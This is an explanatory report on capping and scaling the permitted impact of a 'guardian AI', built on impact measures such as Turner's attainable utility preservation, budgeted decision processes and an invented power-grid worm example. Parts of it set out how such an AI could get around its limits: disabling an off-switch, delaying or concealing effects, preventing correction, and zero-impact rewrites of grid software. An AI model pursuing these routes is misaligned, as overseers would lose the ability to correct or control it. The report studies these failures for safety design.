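# Impact allowances that grow with the threat: tiers, time limits and renewal for a guardian AI

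## What a guardian AI is and why a fixed limit on its impact fails

A guardian AI is a powerful AI whose only job is to prevent catastrophes. It watches for a short list of dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on essential infrastructure, and steps in when one appears, but it should do almost nothing between emergencies. It does not govern, manage the economy or try to improve people's lives.

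An AI system strong enough to stop a catastrophe could also cause one, through a mistake in its goals, a false alarm or the ambitions of whoever controls it. One response is to limit how much the system may change the world in a given period, whatever its reasons. The limit stays low on ordinary days, rises when a serious threat appears and falls again when the threat has gone. Nobody seems to have published a complete design of this kind, but the parts exist separately in research on AI systems that avoid side effects, proposals for a limited protective AI, software that gives automated agents a risk budget and, by analogy only, the emergency powers of human governments.

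### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a well-known early sketch of a protective AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His nanny would be mildly superhuman, by which he suggests a system perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would be linked to surveillance systems across the world and control a large force of robots. Its designers would write its goals in advance. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing those goals, from rapidly changing its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to stay open to the suggestion that it was misreading its instructions. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

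The nanny's purpose is to buy time before the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far outstrips human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, argues that nobody can practically halt technological progress, that progress lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that people are losing the ability to monitor these developments and prevent the worst of them. He adds that a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could launch a Singularity with a high probability of a good outcome. He considers all of these claims likely but not certain. He also makes the value judgement that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable, so he limits the nanny to 200 years. If the hard problems are still unsolved by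 then, one option he offers is to launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries. He also considers a nanny that would forestall the Singularity for ever.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that a nanny is easier to build than the alternative. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this, arguing that programming a safe nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals stay good for humanity however capable it becomes. Goertzel replied to a similar complaint that the really hard problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it rewrites itself to become vastly more intelligent, and that the nanny avoids this problem by not rewriting itself.

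That answers about half of the objection. A nanny that never changes its goals still needs the right ones to begin with, and it will act on them with robots and worldwide surveillance for two centuries. Goertzel concedes that nobody can specify the goals precisely and that the problem has no perfect solution. People might also discover a fatal flaw just after switching the nanny on, too late to undo it, and his whole reply to this worry is "Oops." The nanny may well be easier to build than a Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser and Salamon seem right that the part that matters most for safety is no easier.

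In this report, a guardian AI has a narrower mandate than Goertzel's nanny. The nanny must also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so it has reasons to rearrange the world every day. Dropping those duties leaves the designers with less to get right, and it means that the guardian has little to do on an ordinary day. But somebody still has to define a catastrophe, and may define it badly. This is the reason for interest in a limit on the guardian's impact that would hold even if its goals were somewhat wrong.

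### Impact measures, penalties and allowances

The usual way to make a goal safe is to add conditions to it. For example, an AI told to cure a person's cancer is also told not to kill her or harm anyone else. A more powerful AI needs more conditions. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) instead try to build an AI that changes little, whatever its goal. An unconstrained AI with the goal of filtering spam might shut down the internet. A low-impact AI with the same goal would filter a few more messages and leave everything else much as it was.

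Limiting an AI's impact requires an impact measure, a rule that gives each action or plan a number for how much it changes the world or what can still be achieved in it. Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall score as U = u − μR, where u is the score for doing the task, R is the measured impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The term μR is the impact penalty, which grows in proportion to the measured impact. They also cap u but not R, so that no success at the task can outweigh unlimited change.

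*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same idea through a household example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and it will knock over a vase in its way unless someone has told it that vases matter. Designers cannot list every kind of "vase" in advance, so the paper suggests penalising change to the environment in general. It also briefly mentions an alternative, giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, but does not develop it. The allowance comes from that suggestion. It is the total measured impact an AI may have in a stated period or against a stated threat.

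An impact penalty works like a fuel tax, and an impact allowance like a fuel ration. A large enough expected gain can justify a large change under a penalty, whereas an AI that has used up its allowance must stop or ask for more, however good its reasons. An allowance is also easier to oversee, because people can check a limit such as "no more than this much today", while the right value of μ, the penalty's weight, means little to anyone. Both depend entirely on the impact measure, though, and Amodei and colleagues warn that it is hard to define. Even a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer describes the state of the room.

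### A worm in the power grid

The numbers in this example are invented. A guardian AI protects the computers that control a power grid. The threat is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help, and the number of infected computers doubles every 6 hours. The guardian's main tool is to take a computer out of service, which stops the worm from spreading through it but also leaves part of the grid without its controls. The guardian's allowance is counted in impact units, each equal to a small reference action, here one computer out of service for one hour. The allowance is 100 units a day in normal times. Three higher tiers, or fixed levels of permission, allow 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 units a day.

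The unit includes time because in cyber defence the length of a restriction matters as much as its breadth. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a proposal for an autonomous cyber defender, some attacks have no safe automatic repair, so the defender can only contain them. Lifting the restriction too early lets the attacker back in with a stolen credential, while keeping it indefinitely causes more and more disruption to operations. Isolating ten computers for a month affects the grid more than isolating ten for an hour, and a count of computers alone would not capture this difference.

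The table shows an outbreak that starts from a single computer, under the generous assumptions that the guardian can identify every infected computer and that isolation stops the worm completely.

| Hours since first infection | Infected computers | Units needed to isolate them all for a day | Smallest daily allowance that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 100 |
| 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,000 |
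| 48 | 256 | 6,144 | 10,000 |
| 72 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 100,000 |
| 78 | 8,192 | 196,608 | none |

### Why one number cannot serve every day

Suppose the designers have to pick one fixed allowance. At 100 units a day, the guardian can keep four computers out of service around the clock. The worm reaches four computers after 12 hours. If the guardian starts later than that, its limit prevents it from containing the outbreak.

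With a limit of 100,000 units a day, the guardian can still contain the worm on the third day. On a day with no worm, it can also switch off more than 4,000 healthy control computers and stay within its limit. A faulty sensor or a badly worded goal could cause this, and the result might be the blackout the guardian exists to prevent. A limit in between has some of each fault. With 1,000 units, the guardian has until hour 30 to act, and on a day with no worm it can still keep 41 healthy computers switched off.

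Researchers described a version of this problem before anyone applied it to guardians. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the obvious way to set the penalty strength μ, which is to start so high that the AI does nothing and then lower μ until the AI does something useful. They point out that the designers might take a million steps in which nothing happens and then, on the next step, skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. They also suggest that in some cases there may be no useful range, because the mere news that the AI had acted could change economic policy or the future development of AI. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes much the same problem in environments that react strongly to the agent's actions, where the agent acts only if the penalty is weak and may then do harm.

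These arguments concern penalties, and only some of them apply to a fixed limit. An overseer who grants 100 computer-hours knows the worst case in advance, at least if the measure is sound, so a sudden leap into the dangerous range is less of a worry. The argument that stopping a catastrophe is itself a large change still applies. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an asteroid is on course for Earth, and a single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that would deflect it.

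One proposed workaround uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each supplies one of the laser's two coordinates and cares about its impact only in the case where the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate changes nothing and each AI is willing to do it. With both coordinates correct, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails once each AI can detect that the other is running, as a guardian with wide surveillance would. It also suits a single act that people can specify beforehand, which a fight against a spreading worm is not.

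Another option is to leave the good results out of the count. If the task is to stop the worm, then nothing that follows from stopping it counts toward the limit. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Low impact* gives a reason to distrust this approach. Suppose an AI is told to paint all cars pink, and whatever follows from the cars being pink is exempt. People may then notice their pink cars, as intended. But if the AI used self-replicating nanomachines as paint, their continued replication would be exempt too. Separating the welcome consequences from the unwelcome ones takes a judgement about what is good, and the appeal of low impact was that designers would not have to write that judgement down.

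A threat-scaled allowance keeps the same measure of impact but changes the limit. The guardian has 100 units a day when nothing is wrong, and more when the assessed severity of a threat justifies it. This resolves the conflict between ordinary days and emergencies, but it makes safety depend on the assessment, because a false alarm at the highest level gives the guardian 100,000 units on a day when it should have had 100. Safety also depends on speed. In the example, every six hours of delay doubles the number of computers the guardian must isolate, and after hour 72 even the highest tier is too small.

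### What exists in print

Published designs contain either a budget or a response that grows with the threat. Among those with a budget, *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) is the closest to an impact allowance for a guardian AI. It covers fleets of AI agents that spend money, delete data and take other actions they cannot fully undo. Before each action, trusted software out of the agents' reach estimates the loss that would remain after any recovery and charges it to a shared running account. If the charge would take the account over its limit for the period, the software refuses the action. In a simulation, fifty purchasing agents reacted to the same price alert. Each kept to its own cap, but together they exceeded the owner's risk limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget, they never exceeded the limit.

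The same simulation gives a rough measure of the problem with a fixed limit. A budget equal to the owner's risk limit let through all of the routine purchases but only 14% of the sudden burst. Larger budgets let through more of the burst, but those above one and a half times the risk limit made overspending more likely. Refusing the burst was mostly a good result in that setting, since nobody had approved the purchases. But a guardian AI would need a burst of activity to respond to an emergency, and a limit that refused most of it would keep the AI from doing its job.

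*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a related gate that prices an agent's actions against a budget. When the budget cannot cover an action, the gate substitutes a harmless version, such as a trial run that changes nothing, or passes the decision to a person. The budget does not grow with outside danger. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), which covers self-repairing computer systems for ships, lists "proportional response" among six design principles. The software it describes, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, adjusts how it regenerates itself as the outside threat level changes, but the paper sets no allowance on the total effect of those responses.

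Mohammadi also offers an alternative to the threat-scaled allowance for emergencies. When an agent needs more than its budget, the budget stays the same. A human or other authority grants a separate, recorded exception, and the software charges the action to that exception. For the worm at hour 24, the guardian would keep its 100 units and get another 284 for the sixteen infected computers. Moving up a tier would give it 1,000 units, 616 more than it needs that day. The exception is the tighter permission, but someone must approve a new figure each time the worm outgrows the old one, and the worm doubles every six hours.

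## How impact is counted and charged against an allowance

The allowance in the power-grid example was measured in computers out of service. That unit suits one tool in one network. A guardian AI with many tools needs a measure that puts very different actions on a single scale without requiring a list of everything people value. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed such a measure, attainable utility preservation, which includes a formula, a unit and a budget.

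### Impact as a change in what is still achievable

Turner started from a dilemma in measures that count effects on the world. An AI penalized for every change, including changes other people make, has a reason to stop people from changing anything, while an AI penalized only for its own changes has a reason to get other people to make them. He proposed counting changes in the ability to reach goals instead. Making one paperclip leaves almost every other goal as reachable as before, whereas turning the planet into paperclips makes nearly every other goal unreachable.

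The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. An AI that takes over a data centre may destroy nothing, but afterwards it can do more towards almost any goal. Counting gains matters a great deal for a guardian, because it could use an emergency to gain power without breaking anything.

The formula measures the AI's own ability to reach goals, and Turner assumes that human ability changes along with it. This assumption can fail. For example, if a guardian locks the staff out of a control room but keeps its own access, the staff can do much less than before, but the formula counts little impact because the guardian's own ability barely changes. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) raise the related danger that an agent trying to keep its own options open may do so by preventing people from correcting it.

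### The formula and the paperclip

For any goal u, write Q(u, a) for the best score on u that the AI could reach if it took action a and then devoted itself to u for a fixed number of steps. Scores run from 0 to 1. The penalty for the action is

Penalty(a) = Σ w(u) × |Q(u, a) − Q(u, nothing)|

where the sum runs over a set of goals, w(u) is the weight of each goal, and "nothing" means waiting. For each goal, the formula compares the AI's prospects after acting with its prospects after waiting, and counts the difference whichever way it goes. Turner's full version covers every goal that a computer could score and gives simpler goals more weight. No real machine could compute that, so practical versions use a small set. He conjectures that even a random set would work, because power helps with almost any goal.

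An AI with a plan of several steps is charged for each step separately. To find the charge for the second step, it compares what happens if it takes both steps and then waits with what happens if it takes only the first step and then waits.

Turner sets the scale for penalties with a small reference action, such as signaling a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for sending the signal is the impact unit. The AI recalculates the unit at every step and keeps the smallest value above zero it has found, because a unit that is too small only makes the AI more cautious. Any action the AI expects to inflate the unit gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any plan can gain. If the unit falls to zero, every action except waiting gets the same penalty, so the AI stops.

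The allowance is N of these units. The AI grades a plan by

score = u(plan) − (total penalties) ÷ (N × impact unit)

where u is now the AI's main goal. Since u cannot exceed 1, a plan that costs more than N units scores below zero. Waiting never scores below zero, so the AI never chooses such a plan. An overseer who sets N at 100 has limited the AI to the measured impact of 100 paperclips.

This way of counting impact also penalizes resisting shutdown, because an AI that is off can reach no goals and scores 0 on all of them. In one of Turner's examples, the AI thinks it 95% likely that a person will shut it down. Disabling the off-switch would raise its score on every goal from 0 to 1 in those cases, so the penalty is 0.95. With a unit of 0.5, this comes to 1.9 units, so an AI with an allowance of one unit never does it. But the protection weakens as the allowance grows. With an allowance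 of two units (N = 2), the act fits within the limit, and a large enough gain could justify it. A guardian whose allowance rises a thousandfold in an emergency would need some other safeguard for its off-switch.

### A bucket of paint and a closet

Turner works through a small case by hand. An AI is in a room with a bucket of paint. It can knock over the bucket, which paints the square beside it, enter a closet through a one-way door, or do nothing. Its main goal is a painted square. The penalty uses four goals, each weighted ¼: the square is painted, the square is not painted, the AI is in the closet, and the AI is not in the closet. The unit is 0.5 and N is 1.

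| | Do nothing | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on "painted" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best score on "not painted" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best score on "in the closet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best score on "not in the closet" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| Penalty in impact units | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Main goal minus penalty | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The AI paints the square and then does nothing. Painting makes a visible mess and entering the closet only moves the AI, but entering the closet counts as twice the impact because the one-way door closes off two goals and the paint closes off one.

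### Why past charges stay and repairs earn nothing

If the AI applied this formula afresh at every step, it could exceed its allowance without ever planning to. Suppose that pressing a button uses a tenth of the allowance and usually achieves something. No single plan would include more than a few presses. But if the presses kept failing, the AI would keep making new plans to press the button, each ignoring the allowance already used. Turner therefore subtracts all past penalties from every plan that involves any action, and exempts waiting. The penalties continue to count until the end of a long period, for which he suggests 100 years.

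Past charges also count against new action, so a guardian that had already dealt with one emergency would need a better reason to deal with the next. An AI that has used half of its allowance acts again only if the new plan's gain in score exceeds the plan's own impact charge by more than half of the maximum score.

Repairing damage does not restore any of the allowance, and the repair is itself charged as a further change. Turner proves in his second lemma that the running total of penalties can never fall, because each penalty is an absolute value and so cannot be negative.

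The rule is this strict because refunds can reward an AI for undoing its own good work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes a standard case in which an AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the AI is penalized for every difference between the actual world and the world in which it did nothing, the unbroken vase counts as impact. So after collecting its reward, the AI has a reason to put the vase back on the belt. A guardian with refunds could have the same reason to release the worm again after stopping it.

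The rule against refunds discourages useful repairs too. In another case from the same paper, an AI goes out to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase in the house if the AI leaves the front door open. Turner's step-by-step comparison charges the AI for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. The paper describes the problem as unsolved and calls for a new point of comparison that would let the AI close the door but give it no reason to return the first vase to the belt.

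Quarantine raises the same problem as the open door. Isolating a computer uses units of the allowance, and reconnecting it uses further units because that is another change. A guardian with little allowance left might therefore leave healthy computers cut off. Counting computer-hours, as in the worm example, avoids this because the charge stops when the computer returns to service. Mohammadi's irreversibility budget avoids it by charging only for the loss that would remain after recovery, so an action that people can undo uses little of the allowance from the start. This seems the better rule for a guardian, provided that somebody carries out the recovery.

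### A cap on impact and a price on impact

Impact can be limited by a cap, like a fuel ration, or by a penalty, like a fuel tax, and a single number R can set either. Under a cap, the AI picks the highest-scoring plan whose impact is at most R. Under a penalty, it picks the plan with the highest value of score − (impact / R), so R units of impact cancel one point of score.

The invented figures below show how much this matters. The guardian faces the worm with R = 1,000 units, and its score is the damage it prevents, in millions of dollars. The last column divides that score by 20 because Turner's formula requires a score from 0 to 1.

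| Plan | Damage prevented | Impact | Score minus impact ÷ 1,000 | The same, with scores from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate 16 infected computers for a day | $5.0m | 384 | 4.6 | −0.13 |
| Isolate them and their neighbours | $5.2m | 990 | 4.2 | −0.73 |
| Isolate the whole region | $20m | 6,000 | 14 | −5 |

When the score is in dollars, the impact penalty leads to the whole-region plan, which has six times the intended impact. When the score is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the penalty leads to waiting, although a useful plan would use only 384 units. The cap never allows more than 1,000 units, but because impact below that limit carries no penalty, it leads to the 990-unit plan, which uses 606 more units than the 384-unit plan to prevent another $0.2 million of damage.

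Only a cap is properly called an allowance. Turner's formula penalizes each unit of impact, which also works as a cap because the score cannot exceed 1. But a plan that uses all N units needs a perfect score just to equal waiting, so the AI will usually stay well below the number its overseers granted. A guardian would do better with a hard cap and a mild penalty for impact below it. In the example, with a cap of 1,000 units and the dollar price as the penalty, the AI chooses the 384-unit plan.

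### Making the remaining allowance part of the AI's decisions

With a hard cap, the best action depends on how much allowance is left. A guardian with 900 units can isolate all sixteen computers for a day. With 300, it can isolate twelve and has to choose which.

The standard model for such choices is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A rule that picks an action in each state is a policy. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each action and a limit on the total cost. Its main limitation, as Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) point out in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, is that the designers must choose the limit before training and cannot change it afterwards. That would rule out an allowance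 that grows with the threat.

Budgeted Markov decision processes remove this limitation. Boutilier and Lu introduced them in 2016 in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which treats the remaining budget as part of the state and finds the best policy for every budget level at once. The setting is online advertising, where one advertiser divides a single budget among many potential customers. Each extra dollar spent on a customer gains no more than the one before, so the advertiser can divide the budget well by always spending the next dollar on the customer where it gains most.

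A guardian with one allowance for several threats could try the same rule, but the rule assumes that customers (here, the threats) do not affect one another, and that assumption fails for a worm and a power cut in the same grid.

The smooth returns also depend on random choice. Suppose that stopping the worm takes 384 units and the guardian has 192. A randomised policy could spend 384 units half of the time and nothing the other half, which averages 192. Boutilier and Lu require only that the budget holds on average. They consider this suitable when a policy runs many times and money can move between runs, and they say their model can also handle strict limits. A guardian may face a single emergency, where a limit on the average does little to control how much impact it has.

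A limit that holds on every run is the aim of Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*. They add the remaining budget z to the state and update it after each step:

z(next) = (z − cost of the step) ÷ γ

The starting value of z is the full budget, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later costs count for less. If z falls below zero, the AI incurs an infinite cost, so the best policy avoids that wherever it can. In practice a large finite number replaces infinity, so the guarantee is approximate. Costs are never negative, so the AI can't restore any budget it has used, as in Turner's account. A policy trained with one budget also worked with others, and Sootla and colleagues could train one policy for a whole range of budgets by varying the starting budget.

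The guardian's account should use γ = 1, with no discount, because a blackout next month does as much harm as one today. With γ = 0.99, if the AI uses none of its budget for 100 steps, the remaining budget grows from 100 to 273 to compensate for the lower weight of later impact.

With Turner's penalty as the cost, the guardian starts with N units and subtracts Penalty ÷ impact unit after each action. It may not take an action that would bring the balance below zero. Operators can add units in an emergency or remove them afterwards, and a policy trained over the whole range of balances adjusts without retraining. Carrara and colleagues built their method to allow this kind of change in real time. It converged on a stable solution in their tests on a simulated dialogue system and simulated driving, although they show that convergence is not guaranteed.

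Mohammadi's software enforces its budget from outside the agents. An AI that knows its remaining budget can also plan around it and avoid starting something it cannot finish. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) proposes a rule for doing this. For each state and action, its method estimates the least budget that any policy could use from there, and permits the action only if at least that much remains. A guardian that followed this rule would not begin a day-long quarantine with only enough units for half a day.

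The rule is harder to apply when outcomes are random, because the estimate is an average. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a situation that needs no further units or to one that needs 100. The average is 50, so a guardian with 60 units may take the action, but half the time it ends up 40 units short. Brahmanage and Kumar show that tracking the exact remaining budget fails in such cases, and they track a different quantity.

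Their method learns entirely from existing records, with no trial and error in the live system. They tested it on standard benchmarks and on records of ships in the crowded Singapore Strait, and report that it matched or beat existing methods. A guardian would also need to learn without practising on real disasters, but there is no archive of engineered pandemics comparable to the strait's daily traffic records.

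### What the experiments tested

Turner first tested his penalty in 2018 on gridworlds, small maps of squares that a simple agent moves around. The agent had to reach a goal without permanently pushing a block into a corner, breaking a vase, running over a dog or stopping a person from eating. Turner took the results as support for the basic idea but conceded that the tests were simple. In the dog test, the agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path, because the formula assumes that the agent will stop after each step, and stopping in the path would get in the dog's way.

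In a 2022 experiment, Turner and colleagues used two gridworlds, Options and Damage. In Options, the agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, but it cannot get the crate back out. In Damage, it can bump into a person who paces back and forth. One agent only pursued the goal, while the other also received a penalty based on 20 randomly generated goals.

Each run lasted 20 steps. The researchers assumed that people would reveal their true objective at step 10, and scored each agent on the reward it had earned under that objective by then plus the most it could still earn. They did this for 1,000 random objectives, the intended objective (reach the goal, avoid the side effect) and its exact reverse.

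| Result for the penalised agent | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random objectives on which it did better, out of 1,000 | 780 | 493 |
| Average lead | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median lead | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Lead on the intended objective | 472 | 495 |
| Lead on the reverse of the intended objective | −2 | −20 |

The penalised agent did far better on the intended objective and only slightly worse on its reverse, so it had kept its ability to pursue either one. On random objectives it had a clear advantage in Options and almost none in Damage, and the researchers do not know why.

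They also tried a version without the absolute value, which penalizes the agent for gaining ability and rewards it for losing ability. The agent chose the same actions under both rules, apparently because the gridworlds were too small to reveal a difference. In the real world the two rules could lead to very different behaviour, since the second would reward a guardian for wrecking its own options.

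The experiment tested less than the full 2018 design. Its penalty has a fixed strength, with no impact unit, no N and no record of past impact, so it discourages impact but sets no allowance. The researchers chose small maps so that they could calculate every value exactly. In 2020, Turner and other colleagues applied the method to SafeLife, a test environment far too large for exact calculation, and left the same scoring there to future work. The budgets proposed for AI agents in 2026, such as Mohammadi's, mostly avoid a general measure of impact.

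### Where the measure still fails

Attainable utility preservation compares every action with waiting, and waiting is not always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. A guardian halfway through rerouting power around a failed station is in the same position. The formula also assumes that the AI will do nothing after each action, so it leaves out the later steps needed to complete what the AI started. The paper suggests using the AI's own planned behaviour for those steps, but leaves the details to future work.

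The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It will choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and a slightly larger amount from another reaction would be harmless. Making the penalty weaker or stronger does not help, because the plant either releases the toxic waste or stands idle. Designers can tell the AI which effects are bad by choosing the goals in the formula, but then they are specifying values again.

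A capable AI may have more trouble with the measure than a simple one because it can predict distant consequences of small actions in detail. More of what it does therefore registers as impact, which gives it more reason to do nothing. The paper proposes comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, averaged over outside disturbances, so that ordinary randomness does not count against the AI. It also suggests using a high penalty as a signal to ask a person. That suits a guardian well when there is time to ask, though time is limited with the worm, which doubles every six hours.

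Turner lists ways in which an AI could get around the penalty. It could delay an effect until impact is no longer being counted, take early steps that hide the impact of later ones, or conceal its actions so that people do not react to them. His remedy is to reject any action that does not help the main goal more than waiting would. He conjectures that this would work because a plan to dodge the penalty should contain at least one such action. The threat of shutdown can also encourage concealment, because an AI that is penalized heavily for any change in its chance of shutdown will do small harms only when it is almost certain that nobody will find out.

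The total also depends on how finely the designers divide the AI's actions. Splitting an action into smaller steps can raise its total charge but never lower it, while the paperclip remains a single action. An allowance of 100 units therefore permits less in a system that acts every second than in one that acts every minute.

### What a wrong count does to the rest of the design

Every tier, time limit and reserve uses the same units, so an error in the count affects all of them. If the measure in the worm example gives a tenth of the real impact for every action, the ordinary allowance of 100 units permits 1,000 units of real change, and the highest tier permits a million. If the measure is ten times too high, isolating one computer for a day counts as 240 units, and the guardian needs a higher tier at the first infection. The highest tier is then too small at hour 54, when 512 computers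 carry the worm, whereas with a correct count it lasts until after hour 72.

If designers discover that the impact measure is wrong by the same factor for every action, they can correct it by changing all the allowances by that factor. An error that affects only some actions is much worse. The unit in the worm example counts computers out of service, so rewriting the control software on every computer in the grid, while all of them keep running, counts as zero impact. The guardian could do this under any allowance, on an ordinary day as easily as in an emergency. A hard cap even pushes the AI towards such plans, because it looks for the best plan within its allowance and a plan with zero counted impact is never ruled out.

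The other safeguards would not catch the rewrite either. When a raised allowance expires, the guardian loses units it never needed for the rewrite, and the new software stays in place. A reserve limits how many units the guardian can save up, but the rewrite uses none. The people deciding on a renewal would see from the account that the guardian had used very little of its allowance. Attainable utility preservation would charge for the rewrite if it gave the guardian new control over the computers, but if the guardian already had that control, the charge could again be close to zero.

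## How the allowance rises with the severity of the threat

In the worm example, the guardian has 100 units a day in ordinary times and needs a rule for getting more when a threat appears. The simplest rule makes the allowance proportional to the damage that people expect:

allowance = the smaller of C and k × p × L

Here p is the probability that the threat comes true if nobody acts, and L is the expected loss if it does. C is a ceiling that applies however bad the threat is. The constant k is the amount of impact the guardian may cause for each unit of damage it is trying to prevent. The ordinary 100 units remain available whatever the formula gives. Except for the figures credited to Turner, all the numbers in this section are invented.

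### The rule at work

Suppose the grid has 10,000 control computers, and both loss and impact are counted in machine-hours, where one machine-hour is one computer out of service for one hour. The worm has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000 machine-hours, and k is 0.1. The allowance is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 machine-hours, so the guardian may cause one machine-hour of downtime for every ten it expects from the worm. A k well below 1 makes sense because the estimates may be wrong and the response may not work.

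The rule lets the guardian act on weak evidence if it acts early. At hour 24, isolating the infected computers for a day takes 384 units, which the rule grants once the probability of the million-hour loss reaches 0.4%. At hour 48, isolation takes 6,144 units, which requires a probability of 6%. At hour 72, it takes 98,304 units, which requires near certainty. By hour 78, the rule grants only 100,000 units even at complete certainty, about half of what the guardian needs.

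A one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 billion machine-hours, roughly eleven million computers out of service for a year, gives the same allowance as the worm, 10,000 units. But nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-million chance, and the allowance differs tenfold between them. The rule is also easy to exploit, because anyone who sends the guardian a threat can invent a loss large enough to produce a large allowance even if the guardian barely believes it.

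A ceiling limits the damage from such claims. If the grid fails once 5,000 control computers have been off for a day, causing a blackout uses 120,000 units, so a ceiling of 100,000 stops even a completely mistaken guardian from causing one. The overseers should set C based on how much damage they could survive if the guardian were wrong, which doesn't depend on the size of the threat.

The ceiling does not limit the allowance in the one-in-a-million case, though, because 10,000 units is well below it. Limiting it there requires a minimum probability, say one in a thousand, below which the allowance does not rise.

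The usual objections to ignoring small probabilities are that any cutoff is arbitrary and that it leaves out some outcomes that matter a great deal. The second objection is awkward for a guardian, whose job is to deal with rare disasters, but it is much weaker if the probability in the formula is the chance that a particular threat is already under way. The yearly risk of an engineered pandemic, though perhaps small, is a reason to build a guardian, but not to raise its allowance on a day when nothing has happened. Below the cutoff, the guardian can still use its ordinary 100 units to investigate, and what it finds will raise or lower the probability.

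Whether a threat reaches the cutoff also depends on how people describe it. If a worm could enter through any of twenty suppliers, with a 0.05% chance for each, then each route falls below the 0.1% cutoff, but the chance that at least one lets the worm in is about 1%. The overseers should therefore apply the cutoff to the combined chance of everything that would cause the same harm.

The formula doesn't account for time. A 10% chance of losing a million machine-hours tonight and the same chance spread over the next ten years both give 10,000 units, although in the second case people have plenty of time to decide what to do. One fix is to include in L only the losses that will become unavoidable before the overseers can meet and decide. If they can answer any request within 12 hours, the guardian needs an allowance only for action that cannot wait that long.

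### Linear, flattening and stepped rules

A linear rule doubles the allowance when the expected loss doubles. A flattening rule adds less to the allowance with each further increase in the expected loss. A stepped rule has a few fixed levels. In the table, the expected loss is p × L, the linear rule gives a tenth of it, and the flattening rule gives ten times its square root. The stepped rule moves up a level when the expected loss reaches 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 machine-hours. All three have a ceiling of 100,000 units.

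| Expected loss (machine-hours) | Linear | Flattening | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 900 | 949 | 100 |
| 11,000 | 1,100 | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,162 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 31,623 | 100,000 |

The flattening rule copes best with bad estimates. If the guardian overestimates the loss by a factor of ten, its allowance is about three times too large, whereas the linear rule makes it ten times too large. But the flattening rule suits the worm poorly, because the impact needed to contain a worm grows as fast as the worm does. At hour 72, when the loss of a million machine-hours is certain, the rule allows the guardian 10,000 units, but containment takes 98,304. The rule would suit a threat that a small action can stop however much is at stake, such as an attacker with a single stolen password. The allowance should grow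 in line with the impact the response needs, which can be very different from the size of the loss.

With a stepped rule, most small errors in the estimate don't affect the allowance, but one that crosses a boundary changes it tenfold. For example, an expected loss of 9,900 gives 100 units and one of 10,000 gives 1,000. The practical advantage of steps is that people can rehearse four levels in advance and check afterwards which one applied, which they can't do for every value on a curve.

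### One allowance for all threats or one for each

When a guardian faces several threats at once, the overseers have to choose between one shared allowance and a separate one for each threat.

Separate allowances make it easier to see what each unit was for, but they also make the total depend on how people divide up the threats. Under the flattening rule, an expected loss of 1,000,000 machine-hours gives 10,000 units if counted as one threat and 100,000 if counted as a hundred equal threats. Under the linear rule, splitting makes no difference until the ceiling applies. A guardian with ten threats then has ten ceilings, so its limit is ten times what the overseers intended. Under a stepped rule, merging threats can raise the total. Two threats of 60,000 machine-hours give 1,000 units each, but a single threat of 120,000 machine-hours gives 10,000.

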